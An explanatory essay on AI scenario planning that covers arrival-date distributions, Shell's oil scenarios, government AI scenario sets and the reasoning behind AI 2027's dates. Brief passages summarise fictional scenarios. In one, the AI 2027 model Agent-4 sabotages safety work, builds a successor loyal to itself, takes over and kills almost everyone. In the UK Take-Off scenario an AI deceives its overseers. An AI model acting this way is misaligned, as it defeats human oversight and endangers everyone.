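# Scenarios for the arrival of transformative AI: scenario planning, attractor states and the single most-likely story

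## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast of a date?

A scenario is a coherent account of how the future could unfold, with causes and consequences. Researchers, companies and governments write scenarios about the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change civilisation on a large scale, to help them decide what to prepare for. A forecast of a date is narrower. It estimates how likely such AI is to exist by a given year, such as 2030 or 2050. Scenarios usually include dates, so readers easily mistake them for forecasts and may then plan for one particular year that the forecaster thinks is probably wrong.

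Forecasters have no agreed threshold for transformative AI. Some mean AI that doubles the worldwide rate of technological progress. Others mean AI that could take control from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers never intended), or AI that has put half of all people permanently out of work. These events could fall years apart, and only an actual takeover would prove that an AI was capable of one. A forecaster can pick a sharper milestone, such as AI able to do 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely. But the date then depends on the last 1% of those jobs, some of which may stay with humans for legal reasons that have no bearing on whether civilisation is changing. Some vagueness is therefore hard to avoid when forecasting the change that matters. It also means that two forecasters who name different years may not disagree, because they may be dating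 different events.

### Dates as a distribution

A careful forecaster assigns a probability to each possible arrival date rather than picking a single year. These probabilities form an arrival distribution. She could build one by sharing out a hundred beads, each worth a 1% chance, among jars labelled with years, according to how likely each year seems to her, and keeping a last jar for "later or never". Here is an invented example.

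| Jar | Beads | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6 | 6 |
| 2028 | 14 | 20 |
| 2029 | 12 | 32 |
| 2030 | 10 | 42 |
| 2031 | 8 | 50 |
| 2032–2035 | 20 | 70 |
| 2036–2045 | 15 | 85 |
| Later or never | 15 | 100 |

2028 has the most beads, so it is the modal date, or mode. It has only 14, so even the most likely year has an 86% chance of being wrong. The fiftieth bead from the left lies in 2031, which makes 2031 the median date, by which she gives the AI an even chance of having arrived. In the same way, the tenth bead (2028) marks the 10th percentile and the ninetieth (some time after 2045, if ever) marks the 90th. The range between them is the 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side.

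Most arrival distributions have this lopsided shape because the AI can't arrive before today but could arrive very late, so the mode tends to come before the median. An average date can't be calculated, because a bead that stands for "never" has no date.

A forecaster's median date moves later as time passes without transformative AI, even if her reasoning doesn't change. Suppose she gave a 6% chance to its arrival by the end of 2027, and that year ends without it. She drops that 6%, and the midpoint of the remaining 94%, which is her new median, falls just past 2031.

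A probability distribution over arrival dates doesn't describe who builds the AI, whether governments step in, or what happens to anyone's job. A scenario describes all of that, and it normally has to include some dates to do so. But many different scenarios could have the AI arriving in 2028, and many of those could happen three years later with small changes. A planner can therefore learn a good deal from a scenario whose dates are wrong, and can have an excellent forecast of the arrival date without knowing what to do about it.

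### Predictions, explorations and recommendations

Writers on the future use the word "scenario" loosely. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches those questions to predictive, explorative and normative thinking.

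A predictive scenario is its authors' best guess. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland describe their story as "something like our mode". An exploratory scenario is one of a set meant to cover the range of what could happen, with no claim that any of them is the most likely. The UK government's contrasting AI futures for 2030 are an example. A normative scenario sets out a course its authors recommend. AI Futures Project describes its *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

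The last two titles of that form could easily mislead a reader. Both scenarios come from the same nonprofit and have a year in the name, but 2027 was a guess about when things might happen, while 2040 is a target. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the 2040 essay as a proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until that year.

Researchers disagree about whether predictions should count as scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues include them because many practitioners do, but concede that early scenario writers would have refused. Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) gives a reason to side with the early writers: no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, and exploring it is useful because it widens the range of futures people consider and gives them a common language. That seems right as far as it goes, but readers can learn from a published best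 guess that turns out to be wrong, and a set of scenarios covering everything from stagnation to upheaval is much less likely to be proved wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland point to a different hazard, that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Kahn, Wack and Shell

Scenario planning, the practice of building several contrasting scenarios and testing plans against them, began in American thermonuclear defence projects and spread to corporate planning in the late 1960s, according to Fosbrook (2017) in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*. The main link between the two was Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, says Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell its methods to companies,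 with the oil company Royal Dutch Shell among the early clients. The historian Jenny Andersson, in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), describes a 1967 exercise in which the Shell planners Pierre Wack and Ted Newland looked ahead to 2000. They came up with two possible worlds, one of harmony and free trade and the other of protectionism and state control.

At that time, Shell planned with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed that current trends would continue. Wack, who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, thought such forecasts were dangerous because they were usually about right. They failed when conditions changed sharply, which was when the company needed them.

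Wack's own early scenarios failed too, in a different way. For Shell's French company, he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the openness of the French oil market, into four scenarios that didn't help anyone make decisions. A later set of four global scenarios left Shell's top managers equally unmoved. In *Scenarios*, the first of two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*, Wack (1985) says these scenarios failed because they merely put numbers on uncertainties that everyone could already see. He thought the remedy was to separate what was truly uncertain from "predetermined elements", which are events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. In his example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges knows that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days, and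 further downstream a few days after that.

For Shell the rain was the growth in demand for imported oil. Wack's team listed the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by their capacity to spend more oil money usefully, and concluded that no country had plenty of both. The countries that could pump much more therefore had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. In September 1972 the team showed management one family of scenarios in which supply broke down and another in which it somehow didn't. They built the second family largely to discredit it. One version needed three miracles at once: vast new finds in every oil region, exporters content to drain their fields for other people's benefit, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. (Wack later judged the six scenarios in this package far too many. He opens his second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids*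 (1985), by recalling that he had called another futurist's set of six "impenetrable".)

The oil embargo began in October 1973, and prices quadrupled.

The Ganges comparison makes the oil analysis look a little more precise than it was. The timing of a river flood can be predicted, but Wack's team had no such timetable for the oil disruption. Their 1972 scenarios put it in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. Wack's article accordingly claims only that Shell was ready for "the eventuality—if not the timing". By his account, the team was dealing with this uncertainty by 1973 by varying the date while keeping the story the same. They added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. They also simulated the shock before, during and after an economic downturn.

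### How much the Shell story proves

Shell's anniversary book, Shell (2013), gives a grander version, in which decision makers were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it. *Four decades of business scenarios* traces the method's early promise largely to this one success. That is a lot to base on a single case described mainly by people who took part in it.

Even by Wack's estimate, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 scenarios. He adds that the events of October 1973 soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. If so, much of the change in managers' views was due to the embargo. The price rise was also larger than the scenarios allowed for. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, reports that oil reached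 $6.15 a barrel in the highest case of the January 1973 scenario book. He also recalls privately giving Shell's chairman a guess of $10 to $12, though outsiders can't check this.

The participants' memories conflict as well. Wack describes "the Rapids", his picture of Shell as a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, as part of the 1973 scenarios, before the oil shock. Jefferson dates the term to a report of October 1974, a year after the shock. Andersson, working from the archive, writes that the planners started on the Rapids scenarios in 1971. The river diagram that Turnbull reproduces comes from the October 1974 report, though that doesn't rule out an earlier version.

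A bigger problem is that nobody knows what Shell would have done without scenarios. BP had a study predicting that OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, would constrain supply, and other companies also warned governments of shortages, so good oil analysts may have been enough. The scenarios also had costs. Jefferson links the 1971 work, which envisaged a larger role for coal and nuclear power, to Shell's 1973 purchase of half of Gulf General Atomics, a reactor business. Shell gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built at a profit.

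The people who told this story also had a commercial interest in it. Wack was already a consultant when he wrote the articles, and in 1988 he helped found the Global Business Network, which used scenarios to train and advise the leaders of large companies. Fosbrook has questioned whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operational strategy at all. Turnbull, who read Wack's papers, thinks this goes too far and that the work did influence the company and, less directly, British ministers. He is probably right, but the scenarios could have influenced them without improving their decisions.

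According to Harvard Business Review (2013), scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. If so, the embargo's arrival doesn't count in its favour. Better evidence would be that companies with scenarios made better decisions than similar companies without them, which Shell's example alone can't show. Failures are also probably underreported, because companies misled by their scenarios have little reason to write about it.

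### One forecaster, two officials

The Shell planners knew that their story had no date, but people who hear AI forecasts often can't tell whether they are hearing a story or a forecast of a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the work on AI 2027, has a probability distribution for when AI will match the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. As of 2026, its mode is 2028, its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

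Suppose the expert briefs two American officials. One writes down "2030", commissions a review that will report in 2029, and leaves the hard choices to the next administration. The other writes down "between next year and after 2050". He might fund both an emergency plan now and a training scheme that needs ten years to produce results, or he might decide that the expert has no idea and do nothing. Both officials heard the expert correctly. By his estimates, there is a 28% chance that the AI arrives during the current presidential term, before the review has reported, and a 37% chance that it arrives only after the next term ends.

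## How are sets of AI scenarios built and used?

Officials who don't want to base a plan on one expert's story can work from several. Designers usually build a set of scenarios by listing what they can't predict, combining the possible outcomes, discarding the combinations that make no sense and writing up a few of the rest. Each step takes judgement, but readers can seldom tell from the finished stories where the designers used it.

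### The British government's five futures

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began as a hurried exercise for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five critical uncertainties, meaning important factors that are hard to predict. These were how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and whether countries cooperate.

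According to the sequel, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team then described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each factor in 2030. With five factors, this gave 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other for consistency and discarded the inconsistent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative, and the team turned these into stories.

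In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", powerful open-source models cause serious accidents and reach people who would misuse them. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", tech firms automate jobs despite a public backlash. In "AI 'Wild West'", many different actors run moderately capable systems, and tools made for crime multiply. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", there is a system that may be too general to test fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors lose interest.

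None of the five scenarios describes a happy future, because the Government Office for Science deliberately left out any that were largely benign. It also left out any action by the UK government, so that officials could add a draft policy to each scenario and see how the policy fared. Because of these choices, the number of unhappy endings is not evidence of how likely an unhappy ending is.

The office replaced the set in June 2026. The new set uses six uncertainties because peer reviewers' comments led the office to separate how widely people use AI from AI's effect on jobs. Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5, with 1 and 5 marking the limits of what the team thinks plausible by 2030. Even a score of 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

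| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(The scores are rougher than they look. Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in the main text and a 2 in an annex.)

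The first two scenarios assume that AI progress slows, the next two that it continues, and the last that it accelerates sharply. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, where it can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace staff outright, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. An employment official can compare the two to see how much depends on things other than the technology.

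Six factors on five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations. The office says it used the same method as before, but its account of the update doesn't mention sorting through all of these or holding another vote. It seems to have rewritten the five existing scenarios, with help from workshops and peer review. The team also added one new scenario, Augmented Growth, for balance, and merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off.

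### Deciding which combinations make sense

The sifting technique is called morphological analysis. Analysts list the factors and the possible values of each, check which pairs of values are incompatible, and keep every combination that contains no such pair. With many factors, this takes much less work than checking every combination, since nine yes/no factors make 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values.

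A small example can use three yes/no factors from *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. "Automated research" means AI makes AI research at least three times faster. "Race" means the American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage. "Treaty" means at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on the most powerful models.

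| | Automated research | Race | Treaty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strike out: race conflicts with treaty |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Keep |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Keep |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Strike out, for both reasons |
| 6 | No | Yes | No | Strike out: no race without automated research |
| 7 | No | No | Yes | Keep, after some argument |
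| 8 | No | No | No | Keep |

Two incompatible pairs have removed three combinations. One of them, race and treaty, may not be incompatible by definition, because governments can agree to limit their strongest models and then cheat by racing to build them. A race in 2028 could also end in a treaty in 2030, so the analyst has to decide whether a combination describes one moment or a whole path.

The Centre for Future Generations excluded scenarios with a race but no automated research, assuming that governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority without the explosive gains that automated research brings. That seems doubtful, since governments may well start racing when they only expect those gains. In the British scenario Open Frontier, AI never fully automates its own research, yet the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres and states are attacking each other's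 computer systems.

Combination 7 could make sense, because the treaty might be the reason that nobody automated the research. A team might still want to delete it, since governments rarely give up a technology that hasn't yet alarmed them. Combination 8 is coherent but a bit dull. A team could drop it because it gives policymakers little to do, but that reason has no bearing on whether the future could happen. The centre openly made a similar cut. It left out worlds where powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) do no large-scale harm, because it thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. It said that it hadn't left them out for being unlikely.

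A mistake in striking pairs has a large effect, because with yes/no factors each struck pair removes a quarter of all combinations: 2 of 8 in the example, 8 of Britain's original 32, and 128 of 512 for nine factors. Four well-chosen strikes are enough to reduce 32 combinations to 13.

Mistakes in these rules can also be hard to spot. The centre ruled out any world that has no treaty and in which one developer leads all its competitors by at least a year while the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one. If the leader is American, those two conditions contradict each other. If the leader is Chinese, both are true, because an American developer that is behind is also less than a year ahead. Taken literally, the rule therefore excludes consistent worlds in which a Chinese developer leads by a year or more, as well as the contradictory ones.

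### From one factor to fourteen

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, mainly varies what AI can do. In its scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and the paper scores the resulting systems on nine groups of abilities, from language to robotics. Eight variants, with names such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI", change the mix of abilities. The paper mostly leaves treaties, wars and job markets to the reader, which suits its audience of governments in very different circumstances.

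The authors give no probabilities, but they conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four courses. Their evidence stops in October 2025, and "stalls" means a plateau at roughly the level AI had reached by then. The British set has no such plateau, since even Slow Burn assumes substantial improvement on 2026. The months between the two publications may explain part of the difference. Still, an official who used only the British scenarios would not test a plan against AI that had stopped improving.

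Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, argues for building scenarios that vary several factors at once. Its argument starts from the poor record of AI forecasting. Experts in a large survey disagreed widely, and their answers shifted with the wording of the questions. Forecasters in a 2019 tournament on AI progress narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, skilled forecasters and specialists debated existential risks for months, but the two groups' views on AI still did not converge. Convergence Analysis concludes that strategists should test their ideas in several futures instead of relying on one.

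The group's simplest example combines three dates for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (in about five years, in about 20, or not in any period that matters for planning), with three levels of difficulty in making it safe. Looking at the nine combinations can reveal effects that neither factor shows alone. For example, arrival in five years might be better than arrival in 20 if safety turns out to be easy, even though the later date sounds better on its own. Hua and Belfield studied how well EU competition law would hold up under different kinds of AI development. Their factors had 486 possible combinations, but they mostly took the factors one at a time, so they could easily have missed effects like this. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning through combinations by hand at around four to six factors.

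The group's case is aimed at researchers choosing between strategies for governing AI, and it still depends on forecasting. The group accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others. Someone then has to judge which scenarios are more likely, which again requires unreliable forecasts. The group answers that scenarios at least help people find the right questions to forecast, which seems fair.

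The Centre for Future Generations used nine factors, which its team chose from an initial 25 because they mattered for big decisions and were reasonably independent of each other. The team dropped job losses because they follow largely from how autonomous AI is, and a Chinese move against Taiwan because it would act through chip supply and the arms race. It reduced the remaining combinations to about ten storylines, and 20 outside experts, none of them directly affiliated with industry, commented on the drafts. Some comments changed the stories; for example, the team had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but it added a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. The five final scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to a take-off. Most have more than one ending, and they are mainly for policymakers. Dropping job losses as a separate factor makes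 sense for an arms-control official, but it makes the set less useful than the British one to anybody planning for unemployment.

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, let far more vary. All three worked at the US National Intelligence University and were writing mainly about international security. They described the future using 14 factors, such as the speed of the transition, who develops the AI and how strong international governance is. Each factor has three or four possible conditions, 46 in all (they count 47). Choosing one condition for each factor gives 15,116,544 possible combinations.

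Fifteen million scenarios are too many to read, so the authors surveyed AI researchers, risk specialists and interested amateurs. They received 79 sets of ratings for how likely each condition was and 42 for how much impact it would have. They averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions and used a clustering algorithm to group similar pairs. The analysts chose the number of groups, and the process produced four scenarios.

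Respondents rated each condition separately, and averaging two separate ratings can't show whether the conditions are likely to occur together. Respondents gave an arms race a likelihood of 67 out of 100, international cooperation 37 and strong international governance 43. Averaging gives an arms race with strong governance a score of 55 and cooperation with strong governance only 40, so the odder pairing looks more likely. Kilian and colleagues removed logically inconsistent pairs, but that only helps when two conditions directly contradict each other.

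Convergence Analysis objects more broadly that these four scenarios are clusters of expert forecasts and can't be more reliable than those forecasts. The scenarios also go out of date when the forecasts do. The 2022 respondents thought advanced general AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years. Four years later, a British government scenario had AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029.

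These projects share people as well as methods. Hobbs and Docherty contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, and the centre's expert group included Kokotajlo and Lifland of AI 2027 and a researcher from Convergence Analysis. The centre also took the British use of morphological analysis as support for its own. If an American–Chinese arms race appears in several sets, that is therefore weaker evidence than several independent opinions would be.

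### Have they changed any decisions?

The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that there is regular demand for them. It recommends three kinds of exercise. In backcasting, officials describe the 2030 they want and work backwards to the steps that would get them there. In stress-testing, they discuss where a policy would fail in each of the five scenarios and what would fix it, without calculating costs or odds. In the third, they introduce an unexpected shock and ask whether the policy would still work.

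In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day-long workshop on AI scenarios with the think tank CIGI. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, according to CIGI's report *AI National Security Scenarios*. The OECD scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a note in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. Members of the review's writing team had earlier advised Hobbs and colleagues.

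Officials have discussed these scenarios, and other experts have drawn on them, but no government appears to have said publicly that it dropped, delayed or rewrote a policy because of one. This is weak evidence that the scenarios are useless, because officials rarely publish the drafts they abandon, and the Canadian workshop ran under a rule against revealing who said what. Still, there is even less evidence that AI scenarios change decisions than there is for Shell's, since Wack at least estimated how many decision centres had acted on his. A department could cheaply collect better evidence by writing down its plan before and after a scenario workshop and letting an auditor compare the two versions.

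### What five stories leave out

Experts who vote for the most "diverse and informative" scenarios are choosing partly by how interesting the scenarios are, so if two futures are equally plausible, the more thought-provoking one is more likely to be chosen. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* openly describes its scenarios as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points" that also had to be plausible.

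The designers can reply that the scenarios are meant to find weaknesses in plans, and easy futures reveal few. That is a good answer for stress-testing, but a weaker one when people use the set as a general picture of what is coming. The Government Office for Science hopes its scenarios will serve as "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking on the future of AI". A baseline chosen partly for its difficulty, with no probabilities attached, could easily make officials more pessimistic than the evidence warrants.

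The other weakness is coverage. Half of the original 32 British combinations had high international cooperation, yet none of the five scenarios published in 2025 scored above 3 out of 5 for it. The 2026 edition fixed that with Augmented Growth but created a different gap. Only Take-Off now scores above 3 for capability, so the only scenario with extremely capable AI also has unsafe AI, fast business adoption, job losses and an arms race.

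The earlier set had more variety at the high-capability end. Two of its stories had the maximum score for capability, one with fairly good safety and very wide use, the other with terrible safety and little use. The scales have changed since, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The team merged the two stories because their themes overlapped. An official using the new five can't explore what happens if AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and stays under control, or if it becomes that good and hardly anyone adopts it. Yet the Government Office for Science itself concedes that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could keep adoption low even when capability is high.

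The office responds that its scenarios aren't mutually exclusive. It says the real future will combine elements of several or move from one to another, and that departments should write their own versions for their own areas. This helps when the elements can be added together, but much less when one element changes the implications of another. Suppose a regulator is planning how to supervise AI that outperforms its own specialists and follows instructions. In Take-Off, the AI deceives its overseers, and in the other four scenarios it isn't yet that capable in every area. No mixture of the five quite describes the future the regulator is planning for, so it would have to notice the gap and write a sixth scenario.

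### Choosing a set for diversity

Some recent work tries to make the choice depend less on which experts take part. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), a preprint on net-zero and similar transitions that has not been peer reviewed, uses an AI model to play the experts. The simulated panel agrees on the factors, their possible states and how each state affects the others. A calculation called cross-impact balance then finds combinations of states in which these influences don't conflict. This is much cheaper than assembling a real panel and easier to repeat, but one model playing twenty experts may give all of them the same blind spots.

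*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) replaces the vote with software. An analyst specifies the actors, what they want, which events are possible and what must be true before each event can happen. She also chooses the "drivers", the outcomes that distinguish one future from another, and a maximum number of events per story. The software then finds every combination of these outcomes that a plausible story can reach within that limit, and returns one story for each. Repeated versions of the same ending therefore can't crowd out a different one, and no one can drop an ending for being dull, as long as the drivers distinguish it from the others.

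The demonstration uses a simplified version of Shell's oil problem. The drivers are whether the exporters' cartel holds together and whether the region goes to war. With up to three events, the basic rules allow 14 sequences, including one where nothing happens. The software rejects ten of them because they contain a war or a cartel split that leads to nothing further. Only two outcomes pass all its tests. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows.

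A larger trial covers six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. They form 15 pairs, each of which could end up at war or at peace, giving 32,768 conceivable outcomes. With a limit of five events, the software finds eight of these outcomes. Five pairs go to war in at least one of the eight. Three of those pairs fought by January 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. No other pair among the six countries did.

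Five pairs of countries drawn at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But nobody who follows the news would choose at random, and Abdelwahed and colleagues built their model after the wars had started, for six countries that included all the combatants. They also counted a two-day exchange of strikes as a war. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. In a second trial, on shipping, the software found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

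They haven't tried the method on AI. An analyst who did would have to write rules for what AI companies, governments and perhaps the AI systems themselves can do, and those rules would be far more contentious than the rules for closing a canal. She would still choose the drivers, so if she left out jobs, two futures with very different unemployment could count as the same. The software also gives a remote possibility as much space as a likely one, and it can't produce an event she didn't think to include.

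## What does a most-likely story say about when transformative AI will arrive?

A planner who reads five scenarios without probabilities learns little about when to expect any of them. A story offered as a best guess can suggest a date, but the most likely date for an event is often earlier than the date by which it will probably have happened. A story built from the most likely next step at every point can give an even earlier date. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a useful example because its authors have explained in some detail where its dates came from.

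### What happens in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland, writing with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI helps it improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. By January 2027 a new model triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal the model. The story then describes four milestones.

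| Date in the story | Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder in AI research, but works faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all the mental work in AI research |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human at AI research |
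| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence | Is much better than the best human at every mental task |

The gaps between milestones shrink from five months to three and then to one, because each system helps to build the next. For each gap, AI 2027 estimates how long humans alone would need to make the software improvements, then shortens the estimate to allow for AI's help. In March, superhuman coders only quadruple OpenBrain's pace, because experiments still need scarce computing power. By September, the pace is about 50 times what humans alone would manage.

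That month, researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging work meant to keep AI under control. Someone leaks their memo in October, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using the model while the company's main Chinese rival is two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's aims, AI gradually takes over both countries' economies and armies, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and its AI turns out to be aligned. But Rodriguez and Cox describe this outcome as an irreversible concentration of power, and the first as human extinction.

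The authors thought the race ending was more likely. In AXRP's August 2026 podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says they added the other ending partly to work out what success would require and partly to keep readers from thinking they were more certain of disaster than they were. The two endings convey some doubt about the outcome but almost none about the date, because they only diverge in October 2027, after AI has already overtaken human researchers.

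### How 2027 got into the title

When the project began in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median was 2027. Lifland remembers this as a median for AGI, though he isn't certain which milestone it referred to and thinks Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence may have been 2030. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to 2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier, from the mid-2030s to about 2031.

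They kept 2027 anyway, because moving a nearly finished story by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. The date followed Kokotajlo's view instead of a compromise because he led the project and had the final say. The other authors still thought 2027 was plausible and close to the most likely year.

The year in the title began as Kokotajlo's median and became a mode because his forecast moved while the story's date stayed the same. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note to the scenario's front page saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The note was accurate, but it came seven months late for readers who had taken the title as the date by which the two forecasters expected AGI.

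The note also covers only the start of the explosive phase, which falls in the modal year. The speed of that phase was roughly the authors' median guess, with AI taking one year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything. They thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest of those speeds, a January 2027 start would lead to superintelligence around the end of 2031.

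Lifland argues that if AI can automate coding after relatively little further progress, the remaining steps to superintelligence probably need less progress too. This makes a nine-month gap between superhuman coder and superintelligence more plausible in a story set in 2027 than it would be on average across possible arrival dates.

### Why the likeliest date tends to be early

The lognormal distribution is a common way to model a lopsided delay. It assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so taking twice as long as the median is exactly as likely as taking half as long. If μ is the centre of that bell curve and σ its standard deviation, then:

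- mode = exp(μ − σ²)
- median = exp(μ)
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

On the logarithmic scale, the mode lies σ² below the centre, which is σ standard deviations. The chance that the event has happened by the modal date is therefore Φ(−σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The wider the uncertainty, the earlier the mode falls relative to the median, and the less likely the event is to have happened by the modal date.

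Suppose a forecaster's mode is two years away and her median is four. The median divided by the mode is exp(σ²), which must equal 2, so σ is about 0.83. The chance of arrival within two years is then Φ(−0.83), or about 20%, and the mean wait is about 5.7 years. (The mean exists here only because a lognormal leaves no chance of "never".)

A story set two years ahead would use her most likely date, the mode, but she would give four-to-one odds that it was too early. She gives the twelve months centred on the mode a 17% chance and the twelve months centred on the median 12%. If she has to choose a single year, the extra five percentage points seem a weak reason to prefer the mode, given those odds.

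A better argument for the early date is that people will have had less time to prepare if it turns out to be right. This is a reason to write about an urgent possibility even if it is unlikely, so it would equally support a story about a date that wasn't the most likely one, provided the writers told readers how likely they thought it was.

### Kokotajlo's distribution in March 2026

Kokotajlo's forecast of expert-level AI, the one the two officials heard, has this lopsided shape, with its mode in 2028 and its median in 2030. As of March 2026, he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by the mode.

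No single lognormal fits his forecast. A 27% chance by the mode implies a σ of about 0.6, which would put the 90th percentile around 2035, a little over twice as far away as the median, but his 90th percentile is after 2050. Lifland's interview suggests one reason for such a long tail. If AGI doesn't come in the next few years, companies won't be able to keep multiplying their computing power and research staff at the present rate, so progress will slow and further delay will become more likely.

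His forecast has also moved both later and earlier over time. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original project, reports in *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the original authors' median forecasts for a superhuman coder became later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's became earlier again in the first months of 2026. That August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the authors' forecasts again and made clear that they were conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible.

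A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI down will usually have an earlier median than one that allows for treaties, pauses and regulation. A reader comparing the two could easily mistake the difference for a change of mind about the technology.

### Five likely steps in a row

A story also depends on many things happening as written. Suppose it has five turning points, and the outcome it describes at each has an 80% chance if the earlier ones went as written. The chance that all five go as written is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

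If each turning point has two possible outcomes, this is still by far the likeliest path. Each path that departs from it at exactly one turning point has only about an 8% chance, but there are five such paths, so the chance of exactly one departure is 41%. Although this is the best single story, at least one of its turns will probably be wrong.

*AI 2027* has far more than five turning points, and some of its outcomes are much less likely than 80%. Lifland recalls putting the chance of its AI developing the particular goals it does at perhaps 10% or 20%. Adding one detail with a 15% chance to the five steps above lowers the story's probability to about 5%.

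Critics can make too much of the low probability of any single story. The probability of a date is the total for every path that leads to it, so it can be much higher than the probability of one story. For example, superintelligence might still come in 2027 if the AI had different goals or the committee voted the other way.

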